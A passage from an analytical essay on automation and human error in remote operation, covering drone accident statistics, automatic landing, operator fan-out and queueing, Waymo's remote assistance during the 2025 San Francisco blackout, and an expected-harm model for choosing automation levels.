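Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* accurately gives the pilot's failure to follow the checklist as the cause, but it covers only the crew's role. In both Reaper accidents, the throttle lever at the ground station did not match the engine's setting, and the system handed over control anyway. A computer can easily compare the two settings. Warning the crew of the mismatch, or delaying the handover until the settings matched, might have prevented both crashes.

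These accidents don't clearly favour either more automation or less. A pilot who had flown the take-off in Africa by hand would have had the lever forward, and an aircraft that completed its climb automatically would not have needed the lever so soon. The danger was in switching between manual and automatic control. But crews hand over drones routinely, and nobody has published the number of successful handovers, so the accidents alone cannot show how risky each handover is.

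### Why operator error went from 40% to 80% of Predator accidents

Nullmeyer and colleagues examined all 30 of the Air Force's Class A Predator accidents in fiscal years 1997 through 2006. Class A is the most serious category, which then meant at least $1 million in damage or a death. Investigators attributed six of the 15 accidents in the first seven years to operators and 12 of the 15 in the last three, a statistically significant increase. These figures alone do not show that crews had become twice as dangerous.

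Over the same period, the overall Class A accident rate fell from 23 per 100,000 flight hours to less than 11. Multiplying each rate by the share of accidents attributed to operators gives the rate of operator-error accidents.

| | 1997–2003 | 2004–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Class A accidents per 100,000 hours | 23 | Under 11 |
| Share attributed to operators | 40% | 80% |
| Implied operator-error accidents per 100,000 hours | 9.2 | Under 8.8 |
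| Implied other accidents per 100,000 hours | 13.8 | Under 2.2 |

The operator-error rate hardly changed. The operators' share of accidents doubled because other accidents, mostly equipment failures, became much rarer. The comparison is imprecise because there were so few accidents. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the later operator-error rate runs from about a third of the earlier rate to two and a half times that rate. The figures therefore don't prove that crews performed equally well in both periods, but they give no good reason to think crews got worse.

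The accident records don't show an effect of automation either. Pilots still landed the Predator by hand, and Nullmeyer and colleagues describe no increase in automation that could explain its falling accident rate. They compare the decline to that of the F-16 fighter in its early years, when it also had both mechanical and human-error problems.

Predator crews became less experienced. Early pilots usually had at least two tours in another aircraft, but by 2006 the average was one. At least half of the new sensor operators came straight from basic training. The number of people taking the crew coordination course rose from about 60 a year to 216. A steady error rate among such inexperienced crews might mean that something else had improved, such as their equipment.

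Investigators cited automation as a cause in two of the 30 accidents and as a contributing factor in two more. Problems with autopilot modes and changes to programmed routes often came up in accidents that happened while the aircraft was flying to or from a target. But the analysis does not show that these problems became more common.

### One control station, two aircraft

The Predator was one of the least automated aircraft in Williams's comparison and had the highest share of accidents involving human factors, but much of its trouble came from the design of its control station. One pilot accidentally started a program that erased the aircraft's onboard memory in flight. The key sequence that controlled the lights was almost the same as the one that cut off the engine. The main flight display did not show whether the autopilot was on, and turning it off meant going through four menus, which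 took about seven seconds.

The Air Force later used the same type of station for the Reaper. *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps* (Taranto, 2013) examined whether errors depend on the aircraft or the station. Taranto analysed 88 human-error accidents from 2006 to 2011, 69 with Predators and 19 with Reapers, and found few differences between the two aircraft in the kinds of error. Taranto concluded that human performance standards should apply to the station rather than the type of aircraft.

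This gives the design view some support, but less than Taranto suggests. The analysis included only 19 Reaper accidents, so it could have missed real differences. It also included no aircraft with a different station, so it cannot show that changing the station would change the errors. Only a comparison before and after a redesign, or between two stations for the same aircraft, could show that.

### How analysts get from 16% to 68%

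Nullmeyer and colleagues list four analyses of American military drones that were done within two years of one another and reached very different conclusions about human error.

| Analysis | What it measured | Human-error share |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2003 | Sources of Predator system failures | 16% |
| Defense Science Board, 2004 | Drone accidents | 17% |
| Williams, 2004 | Class A Predator accidents | 67% |
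| Tvaryanas and colleagues, 2005 | Drone accidents across the services | 68% |

The 16% and 67% figures are both for the Predator. Part of the gap comes from what each analyst counted, since a system failure that the crew handles safely never becomes an accident. Some analysts counted only the most expensive accidents, others included cheaper ones, and some did not say which they included.

The figure also depends on how much a factor must contribute to an accident before an analyst counts it. According to Williams, a 2004 analysis by Tvaryanas found that reports discussed problems between people and the control system in 89% of Predator accidents but named them as a cause in only 44%.

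The share of accidents attributed to human error depends just as much on whose errors are counted. In Taranto's data, 88 of 149 accidents (59%) involved human error, but investigators had assigned only 48 of the 88 to operations. Most of the others came under logistics and maintenance. Counting only the operations accidents gives 32%. Either figure could be correct, but the lower one is better for predicting what would happen without a pilot, because the aircraft would still need mechanics.

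Taranto also tested whether different people classify errors the same way. An aerospace medicine specialist and an aerospace physiologist independently reclassified 12 of the 88 accidents. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 1.00 between these two for the broadest categories, but only 0.53 between each of them and the original investigators. All 12 accidents had already been labelled human error, so the test did not measure how well people agree on whether an accident belongs under that label, which is the judgement the headline percentages depend on.

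### The Predators that automatic landing might have saved

In 2009, John Young, the Pentagon's departing head of acquisition, blamed the Air Force's heavy Predator losses largely on its decision not to install automatic landing. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes him as saying that the service had lost a third of the Predators it ever bought, and that a significant fraction of the losses came from the ground station or the pilot. Christian reports in *No Robot in the Loop Here!* that Young cited dozens of crashes that automatic landing might have prevented.

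By the Pentagon's figures, even a perfect landing system could have saved only about ten Predators, not dozens. A spokesman told reporters that the Air Force had bought 195 Predators and lost 65 in Class A accidents. Human error accounted for 36% of these losses, or about 23, many of them due to problems with the ground station. About 15% of the losses, or roughly ten aircraft, happened during landing. Saving ten aircraft would still be substantial, but the number would be lower if some of those landings failed because of a broken engine or a lost link.

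Young also expected automatic landing, together with other improvements to the ground station, to reduce losses by 25%. That would have prevented about 16 of the 65 losses, and the other improvements would have had to account for at least six of them. This is plausible given the station's faults, but the forecast covers all the improvements combined, not automatic landing alone. Young also attributed the Air Force's higher losses than the Army's to its lack of automatic landing, but this comparison was even weaker because the spokesman had no Army data.

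The case for automatic landing is stronger if it includes accidents that only damaged the aircraft. In Taranto's sample, which included accidents costing as little as $20,000, 24 of the 69 human-error accidents with Predators happened during landing, as did 13 of the 19 with Reapers. These 37 landing accidents make up 42% of the human-error accidents and 25% of all 149 accidents. According to Nullmeyer and colleagues, landing was difficult because the pilot had a narrow view and a delay in the controls, and a bounced landing could break the landing gear and the expensive sensors under the nose.

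Young therefore identified a real problem but overstated how many aircraft it had destroyed. Landing automation could also cause new accidents, as the Shadow's did. The 25% is thus a rough ceiling on the human-error accidents it could remove, not an estimate of the net reduction in accidents.

### What has happened since

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*, the Air Force's Predators, Reapers and Global Hawks together had 3.8 Class A accidents per 100,000 hours by 2011. An Air Force safety engineer attributed the decline to better design and engineering. Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* links the falling rates to practice and rising flight hours. A change in definition may also explain part of the decline. In fiscal year 2010, the damage threshold for a Class A accident rose from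 $1 million to $2 million, and Taranto moved five accidents back into the category to keep the data consistent.

The Air Force did not begin using automatic landing in operational Reaper squadrons until 2021, so automatic landing cannot explain this improvement. Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024) gives a rate of 2.91 Class A accidents per 100,000 hours for unmanned aircraft in fiscal year 2023, compared with 1.18 for crewed aircraft. The unmanned rate was the highest since 2016, when it was 3.58. These rates cover every kind of accident, so they do not show whether automatic landing contributed to the rise.

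Many recent losses had nothing to do with landing. A Reaper fell into the Mediterranean in December 2024 after its propeller came loose from the engine. The manufacturer suspected a retaining ring that had a history of excessive wear, according to *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025). In August 2025, another Reaper's engine failed on its first flight after an engine change, according to a U.S. Air Force accident report. Even landing accidents can have causes that an automatic system might not overcome. In 2023, a Reaper went out of control after touching down at Cannon Air Force Base. Air Force Special Operations Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* attributes the loss of control to an earlier collision with runway lights, which left the pilot unable to steer or brake properly. It also cites pilot error and poor crew coordination.

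Newer Air Force totals are encouraging, but they combine crewed and unmanned aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* (2026) reports that the Air Force had its fewest Class A accidents in a decade in 2025, and that its rate was lower still in the first months of 2026.

The Army's record shows that human error can rise on an aircraft that already lands automatically. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* (Koch, 2021) reports that human error caused 40% of Shadow accidents in fiscal years 2019 to 2021, up from 17% in the previous three years. The rate of Class B and C accidents, the less serious categories, nearly doubled over five years. If the overall accident rate doubled while the human-error share rose this much, the rate of accidents caused by human error rose to about 4.7 times its earlier level. This estimate is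 rough because the periods and categories don't match exactly, but it suggests a large increase.

Shadow crews seem to have made more harmful errors per hour, whereas the share of Predator accidents attributed to human error rose because the machines had improved. The Shadow fleet's annual flying time also fell from 77,286 hours in 2017 to about 30,700 in 2021. Lack of practice may have contributed to the errors, though Koch emphasises poor supervision, training and checklist use.

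Many of the errors Koch describes across Army drones happened while crews were setting up the automation. One crew did not check that the control station had terrain data, and the aircraft flew into the ground. Another entered the wrong instructions for what the aircraft should do if it lost its control link and pointed an antenna the wrong way, and the aircraft ran out of fuel. These cases fit the limited claim that automation changes the kind of errors people make, but they do not show that manual control would have been safer.

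Young's supporters wanted the Air Force to copy the automatic landing of the Army's larger Gray Eagle, formerly called the Warrior. Human error caused an average of 41% of the Gray Eagle's accidents over the five years to 2021. That is slightly more than the 36% reported for lost Predators, but these shares can't be used to judge which aircraft was safer.

### Evidence on the Reaper's landing system

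Promising early results from General Atomics, the Reaper's manufacturer, showed that its automatic landing system worked, but the trial was too small to show that the system was safer than a pilot. In *Predator B Demonstrates Automatic Takeoff and Landing Capability*, Rees (2012) reports 106 automatic landings without a problem and a company executive's prediction that the system would greatly reduce landing incidents. However, 106 successes are also consistent with a failure rate of almost 3% per landing, which would be far too high for routine use.

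The Air Force's newer model made its first automatic landing in 2018 (Unmanned Systems Technology, 2018). The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *MQ-9 Program Office completes ATLC testing* says that tests completed in October 2020 included strong crosswinds and landings after a lost link. Landing after a lost link is an important advantage because a remote pilot cannot land the aircraft without one.

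Operational test pilots first tried the system in February 2021, according to Rio Rosado's *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test*. Their squadron declared it ready that July. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment* presents the system mainly as a way to use airfields that have no specialist landing crew. Bernard (2021) reports that a regular attack squadron at Creech Air Force Base started using it in August.

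All of these tests came from the manufacturer or the Air Force. *MQ-9 Reaper Armed Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS)*, a report by the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, discusses problems such as overheating electronics, but it dates from fiscal year 2016, before the Air Force had the automatic landing system. There appears to be no public independent evaluation of whether automatic landing has reduced Reaper accidents.

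### Counting landings

The Air Force could measure the effect of automatic landing by comparing accidents per landing with and without the system. It would need the number of automatic and manual landings at each base, along with the weather, the crew's experience and the condition of the aircraft. Without these details, the comparison could make automatic landing look safer or more dangerous than it is, since crews might choose it in easy conditions or save it for difficult ones.

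Analysts should classify landings as automatic or manual according to what the crew originally planned. The crew in the Kanoya accident were landing manually only because they had abandoned an automatic landing. Counting the accident as manual would make the automation look safer, because it would leave out a case the automation could not handle. The comparison should also include accidents from all causes, including software, maintenance and mission planning, and use the same rule to decide which accidents involve human error.

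Serious accidents are probably too rare for the Air Force to learn quickly whether automation reduces them. If one manual landing in 2,000 ended in a serious accident and automatic landing halved that risk, the Air Force would need about 100,000 landings of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take ten years if the fleet made 20,000 landings a year. Detecting a difference in hard landings and other minor incidents would take about a year if they were ten times as common as serious accidents and automation reduced them by the same proportion.

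If Air Force squadrons started using the system at different times, analysts could compare each squadron's record before and after the change with the records of squadrons that had not yet adopted it. This would separate the effect of automatic landing from improvements that reached the whole fleet at once, such as more reliable engines. Analysts should study take-offs in the same way, and should count the accident in Africa against the automatic system even though it happened after the pilot had switched to manual control.

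## What happens when one remote operator serves many vehicles

The Air Force assigns a pilot and a sensor operator to each Reaper drone, but driverless-vehicle companies want one person to serve many vehicles, because much of the saving comes from employing fewer people per vehicle. Suppose a better autopilot halves the attention a pilot must give each drone inspecting power lines. The company can leave the pilot with time to spare or add a second drone. If it adds the drone, the pilot is as busy as before, and the company has used the automation to inspect more pylons rather than to supervise each flight more carefully.

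Having one pilot operate several drones can still reduce human error per flight. If a pilot operates two drones at once and makes no more errors per hour than with one, there are half as many errors per flight. The gain disappears if the second drone more than doubles the pilot's errors, for example because both drones need help at the same moment.

### Fan-out and waiting time

The usual estimate of how many vehicles one person can handle is called fan-out. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, explain that it depends on two times. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long a person needs to bring it back up to that level. Then

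fan-out = *NT* / *IT* + 1.

If a drone can fly for nine minutes by itself and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is ten. While the pilot helps one drone, the other nine fly by themselves.

This calculation assumes that each drone asks for help exactly when the pilot finishes with the previous one, and that the pilot works without a pause. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. For these drones, that limit would reduce the number from ten to seven.

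Vehicles also have to wait. A drone may wait in a queue because the pilot is busy with another one, or it may wait because the pilot has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add both delays to the interaction time:

fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1,

where *WT* is the waiting time. In their experiment, the average times were 81.5 seconds for interaction, 35.0 seconds for queueing and 263.7 seconds for problems that nobody had noticed. The table treats these averages as the times for a single request and assumes a neglect time of ten minutes.

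| Delays included | Calculation | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 / 81.5 + 1 | 8.4 |
| Queueing | 600 / 116.5 + 1 | 6.2 |
| Queueing and unnoticed problems | 600 / 380.2 + 1 | 2.6 |

Most of the drop comes from unnoticed problems, so a clear signal that a drone needs attention would help more than a faster pilot or a quicker control panel.

The corrected formula also has a weakness, because waiting time depends on how many vehicles a person handles, and Cummings and Mitchell measured it with four. Their data can show that people were struggling with four drones, but someone with two would have shorter queues, and the data can't show what would happen with forty. Cummings and Mitchell themselves present the formula as an upper limit, not an exact prediction.

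### Too much to do and too little

The waiting times come from 12 people who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. Most were officers or cadets, and nine had some flying experience. After up to two hours of training, each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with thirteen. The lumberjack meta-analysis apparently included this same experiment.

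Three people used each of four planning aids. One aid was a table of times, and another showed the same information as a timeline. A third also highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at the same time and recommended changes to the schedule. The most automated aid armed and fired the weapons unless the person objected within 30 seconds.

In the busier session, drones spent significantly longer in queues and longer with problems that nobody had noticed. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the delays reduced the estimated number of vehicles one operator could control (the fan-out) by 36% with the most automated aid and by as much as 67% with others.

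The aid that recommended schedule changes did badly. People who used it kept trying to perfect the schedule, so they overlooked drones that needed help and then faced several difficult problems at once. The designers had meant the aid to prevent this kind of overload. In the busier session, its users took longer to notice problems than people with the most automated aid (*p* = 0.046). More automation therefore did not steadily improve or worsen supervision. But with three people per aid, one person's habits could have produced much of the difference.

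At the other extreme, a supervisor may have almost nothing to do. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), people supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles planned their own schedules, sometimes imperfectly, and needed a person's input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. As the session went on, people became less able to pay attention, but they generally reacted faster to events generated by the system. Their loss of attention might still have made them miss a fault that produced no prompt.

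MIT News reports that the best performer concentrated for most of the simulation, while the next-highest scorers did almost as well despite being distracted for nearly a third of it. The researchers concluded that people can manage boredom by switching their attention efficiently. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012) describes a related experiment that tested alerts over two four-hour sessions. The alerts seemed to help people who were distracted much of the time but not those who could stay attentive without them.

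These experiments give better evidence of trouble at high workload than at low workload. Four quiet hours in a laboratory are also much shorter than a working month, and the vigilance experiments suggest that rare failures are hard to notice. Adding vehicles until operators are moderately busy may therefore improve supervision of them at first. But a workload that is moderate on average can be far too high for an hour.

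### How many cars each Waymo assistant serves

Waymo's remote assistants are not assigned vehicles to watch, so fan-out does not describe their job very well. A request from a car goes to any available assistant with the right certification, who answers it and returns to a common pool. In February 2026, Waymo said that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one assistant for about 43 cars, but not all the cars are driving at once.

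The amount of driving is a better measure of the workload. Each week, the fleet drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides. With 70 assistants on duty around the clock, that averages about 340 miles and 34 rides per assistant per hour.

These figures don't measure how often the cars need help. If an answer takes 30 seconds and assistants are busy 70% of the time, each answers 84 requests an hour, which would be one for every four miles of driving. If the assistants are mostly idle, requests could be a hundred times rarer. In a letter to Senator Markey (2026), Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers.

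The kinds of requests also change. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told the senator that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in early 2026. Its cars can now handle many of these obstacles without help. This fits Bainbridge's argument that engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, though the remaining requests are not necessarily harder.

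Other kinds of machine may need even less attention. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how long a person spent helping a single robot while it practised handling objects such as a computer mouse and a test tube. In the most demanding task, the robot worked for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of help. Ten such robots would keep an operator busy 31% of the time in that task, and 8.5% in the easiest one. If operators could be busy up to 70% of the time, one person could in theory serve 22 robots in the most demanding task. But nobody tested even ten robots together, and according to the paper, these averages don't limit how many robots might need help at once.

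### When every vehicle asks at once

If requests arrive independently, a single assistant's queue grows slowly at first and then very fast. Let *S* be the average time needed to answer a request and *u* the fraction of time that the assistant is busy. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and vary widely in length, the average wait before an answer begins is

*S* × *u* / (1 − *u*).

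With 30-second answers, a vehicle waits about 13 seconds for an assistant who is busy 30% of the time, 70 seconds for one who is busy 70% of the time, and four and a half minutes at 90%. Waits are shorter with a large pool of assistants, because a few are usually free when others are busy.

Pooling works only if the vehicles have unrelated problems. Fan-out relies on a similar assumption, and Crandall and Cummings (2007) also assume independent tasks in their measures of how well one person can supervise a team of robots. A flood or a power cut violates that assumption by giving hundreds of vehicles the same problem.

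On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for answers and added to the congestion.

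Waymo told the California regulator in a filing that, at the peak of the outage, its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts the number of stalled robotaxis at more than 1,500, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city. Many cars must therefore have stopped more than once.

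The delays affected emergency services. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco quotes the city's emergency management director as saying that her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The same event thus overloaded both the staff who responded to the cars' requests and those who answered the hotline.

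The assistants may have answered every question correctly. Koopman, quoted in Fortune (2025), called the event an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and was adapting them to its current scale. On that account, the error was keeping a procedure that suited a small fleet after the fleet had grown. A count that included only errors by the assistants on duty would omit this one.

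A shortage of assistants may not explain all of the delay, because the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Cars also blocked each other. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, staff may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

If 1,000 cars request help at once, 70 assistants are free and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last car waits about seven minutes. By then, cars that were helped early may have reached another dark traffic signal and rejoined the queue. If better software halves the number of requests per car on an ordinary day, the company can double its fleet without hiring more assistants or making them busier. But if every car still requests help in a blackout, the backlog takes twice as long to clear.

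Waymo has since tried to remove the need for these requests. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a company director as saying that Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars do not need to contact an assistant at dark signals. More automation should reduce a dangerous workload here, but it also means that one mistaken message could affect every car in the region.

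Zoox told Senator Markey that it monitors its remote staff's workload and can make fewer cars available when that workload is high. This prevents ordinary overload, but a company can't easily withdraw cars that are already stuck in traffic. Missy Cummings, who led the drone experiments, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote operation.

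### Wrong answers and remote driving

Public records up to late 2026 contain at least four events in which a remote worker's driving or answer contributed to a crash or traffic violation.

| Date | Company | What the remote worker did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Tesla | Drove a stuck car left and up a kerb | The car hit a metal fence at 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Tesla | Took over after a request for help with navigation | The car hit a construction barricade at 9 mph |
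| January 2026 | Waymo | Answered that a school bus did not have active signals | The car passed the bus illegally, without a crash |
| May 2026 | Tesla | Guided a car out of a dead-end road | The car hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph |

The details of the Tesla crashes come from company reports to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, as described in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). In the first two crashes, the car had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The Houston crash caused only minor damage.

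Three of Tesla's 22 crash reports involved remote driving. Tesla told Senator Markey in a letter that staff take direct control only in rare cases, as a last resort and starting from a standstill. If they drive only a tiny fraction of the fleet's total distance, remote driving must be much more likely per mile to end in a crash than the car's own driving.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because remote staff take over in places where the software has already failed to find a way out, and even a driver in the car might hit things more often there. Interventions that go well do not produce crash reports, so Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision is true by definition. Tesla does not publish how many interventions go well.

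Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. The company said in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training. Its staff therefore have little chance to make the kind of error that Tesla's staff made, but they can still give a wrong answer.

The Austin school bus event is the clearest example, and it happened after Waymo had updated its software. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo said its corrective software was fully in place by 17 November 2025. The car the NTSB described had already stopped for the bus, so a software fix could have prevented the violation only if it also kept the car from requesting help from a remote assistant or from acting on the answer. Public accounts do not establish whether an assistant was involved in the other incidents after the update.

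Remote staff can also help after an accident. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The car had been travelling at 17 mph and was braking when it struck the child, who had minor injuries. Nothing in the preliminary account suggests that an assistant contributed to the collision.

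### What the crash comparisons show about remote staff

Waymo told Senator Markey that, over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison, and the human drivers may have driven on different roads, at different hours or in different weather. But it would be hard to explain so large a gap by those differences alone.

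The figure reflects everything that affects the cars' safety, including errors by remote staff, so it limits how much serious harm those staff could have caused. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers have 100 serious crashes and Waymo's cars have ten. Even if remote assistants and software designers caused all ten, they would have caused fewer than the human drivers did, as long as the drivers were at fault in more than ten of their 100, which is very likely. For serious crashes in this fleet, the comparison is strong evidence against the claim that automation increases the total harm from human error.

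The crash comparison with human drivers doesn't show whether the remote assistants made the cars safer. They might have prevented several crashes, caused one or made no difference, and the total could be the same in each case. The comparison also can't show whether 43 cars per assistant is a safe number, because it doesn't include a fleet with more assistants. It averages over many ordinary days, so an hour of overload has almost no effect on the result.

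Serious crashes are the most important measure of road safety, but crash rates also leave out the two clearest problems with Waymo's remote assistance. Passing the school bus in Austin caused no crash. A stationary car that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes doesn't cause one either, but a patient could die because of the delay.

Counts of less serious crashes have the same limitation. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* gives Waymo's collision rate in California as 7.1 per 100,000 trips in the last quarter of 2025, up by 0.9. That rise might reflect busier streets, new service areas or chance. Without figures on staffing and requests, we can't tell whether remote assistance had anything to do with it.

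Waymo's results also provide little evidence about companies whose staff drive remotely. Tesla's public statistics are not a good substitute, since their methods have drawn criticism. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA about what it called "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety claims.

### Delay, missing cues and control centres for ships

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey compared the delays that companies reported between their vehicles and remote staff. Typical one-way delays for pictures sent from the car to the control centre ranged from 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 at Motional. Waymo's were about 150 milliseconds for staff in the US and 250 for those in the Philippines, who make up half its assistants. Tesla gave no figure, although it is the only one of the seven companies whose remote staff drive the vehicles.

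Research cited by the senator's staff suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Motional's commands take another 80 milliseconds to reach the car. If Motional's staff could drive at Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the car would move 1.7 metres before a response to an event reached it, even if the person reacted instantly.

For remote assistance, this delay is usually small compared with the seconds a person needs to understand the question. The greater danger is that the scene changes before the answer arrives. A school bus might switch on its signals after the assistant has looked. Companies say that their cars check the surroundings again before acting, and Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a driverless Aurora truck should remain safe even if nobody answers. But the San Francisco blackout suggests that a vehicle that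 stops safely can still harm others.

Remote staff also lack cues that would be obvious in the vehicle. In Houston, the remote operator did not see the stump in the grass and could not feel the slope or the first contact, which a driver in the seat would have felt. Extra cameras can supply some of the missing information, but they also give a remote assistant more to watch.

A shore control centre for ships faces the same problems at a different pace. A command sent through a geostationary satellite takes at least a quarter of a second to arrive, and a reply takes just as long. A cargo ship at 15 knots moves only about four metres in that half second, so delay is a minor problem on the open sea, though it could matter beside a quay or when the link is slow.

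Missing cues may matter more. On the bridge, an officer feels the ship roll and hears the engine labour in heavy seas. MUNIN, a European research project on crewless ships, used a simulated shore control centre in which one operator monitored six vessels. An operator there has to detect heavy seas from instruments, and may not check the right one while another ship needs attention. Unnoticed problems of this kind caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment.

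Ships can often sail for hours without help, so the fan-out formula would give a very large number of ships per operator. But ships in the same storm, or using the same satellite, could all need help at the same time. They would also take much longer to stop than a taxi and could not simply pull over.

Simulator trials can reveal what information a shore operator lacks, but a session of a few hours cannot show how often an operator will miss a fault on a voyage of several weeks. There is also very little operating experience to check the trials against, because few ships sail without a crew, and those under remote control often have people on board who can step in.

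### What companies would have to publish

Robotaxi companies have far more data than shipowners, but they publish little of it. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo refused to tell San Francisco's supervisors its ratio of assistants to cars, and that at a conference in January 2026 it did not give California's regulator the number of stalled vehicles. The figure of 1,593 stops became public later.

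Crash reports are not enough, because they miss traffic violations and blocked roads. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* records that the agency opened its investigation of Waymo vehicles passing school buses in October 2025, after seeing a media report about a single event in Atlanta. The CPUC, which regulates robotaxi services in California, used to require reports of collisions and citations but not of cars that had stopped in the road. It has since defined such a stop as one lasting two minutes or more, so different companies can at least count stops the same way.

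Five further figures would go a long way towards showing whether one person can safely serve many vehicles.

| Figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Requests per 1,000 miles, including those the car resolves by itself | How much the fleet depends on people |
| Cars on the road and assistants on duty, hour by hour | The real ratio, including at the busiest times |
| The slowest 1% of answers, as well as the average | Whether queues form when many cars need help |
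| Wrong answers per 1,000, and how many the cars acted on | How often assistants err and how often the software catches it |
| Remote driving sessions and the distance driven | Whether remote driving is more dangerous than the car's own driving |

Companies should publish these figures separately for emergencies, because a few terrible hours would barely change a yearly average. They should also report any harm that followed, including blocked emergency vehicles.

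The most useful comparison would be between an assistant's quiet and busy hours. Suppose assistants give one wrong answer in 1,000 during quiet hours and two in 1,000 during busy hours. Reviewers would need to check about 23,500 answers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only one Waymo ride in ten led to an answered request, the company would collect 40,000 answers a week.

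Much of this information probably exists already. Waymo says it logs every interaction between an assistant and a car, and measures assistants by how correct and how fast their answers are. Reviewers would have to judge the answers without knowing how busy the assistant was or what the car did next, since they might judge an answer more harshly if they knew it led to an incident. They would also need to compare similar requests, because requests may be harder during busy hours.

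## How to choose the degree of automation and design the supervisor's job

To decide how much of a remote task to automate, a company needs to estimate how often the automation will fail, how often a person will correct the failure, and how much harm uncorrected failures will cause. Even rough estimates can rule out some designs.

### The expected-harm calculation

The inequality for the strong form of the automation paradox can also guide a single decision, such as whether to install automatic landing on a drone. Per 1,000 landings, let *M* be the number of manual accidents and *q* the number of automation failures. As before, *m* is the fraction of failures that the supervisor mishandles, and *k* is the harm of each resulting accident relative to a manual one. Leaving out errors made while the automation works, automatic landing does less harm if

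*q* × *m* × *k* < *M*.

If *M* is 1, the system fails once in 2,000 landings, and the supervisor misses half the failures, there will be 0.25 accidents per 1,000 landings, a quarter of the manual rate. But pilots might mostly break landing gear, while a faulty automatic system might fly into a hangar. If each automatic accident does four times the harm of a manual one, the two arrangements are equally harmful. At five times the harm, 1,000 automatic landings do as much damage as 1.25 manual accidents, so the company should keep its pilots.

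Errors made while the automation is working, such as entering the wrong runway height, add *r* to the left side. A company that leaves out *r* will overestimate the benefit of automation.

The company also has to know *q*, which takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that the system fails less than once in 2,000 landings, the company would need to see about 6,000 landings in a row without a failure.

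### A limit on the automation paradox

Endsley expects supervisors to miss a larger fraction of failures as automation becomes more reliable. If she is right, an upgrade lowers *q* but raises *m*. Because *m* can't exceed 1, its rise can cancel only a limited amount of the benefit.

| | Failures per 1,000 landings | Fraction missed | Accidents per 1,000 landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
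| After a small upgrade | 0.4 | 70% | 0.28 |
| After a large upgrade | 0.2 | 100% | 0.20 |

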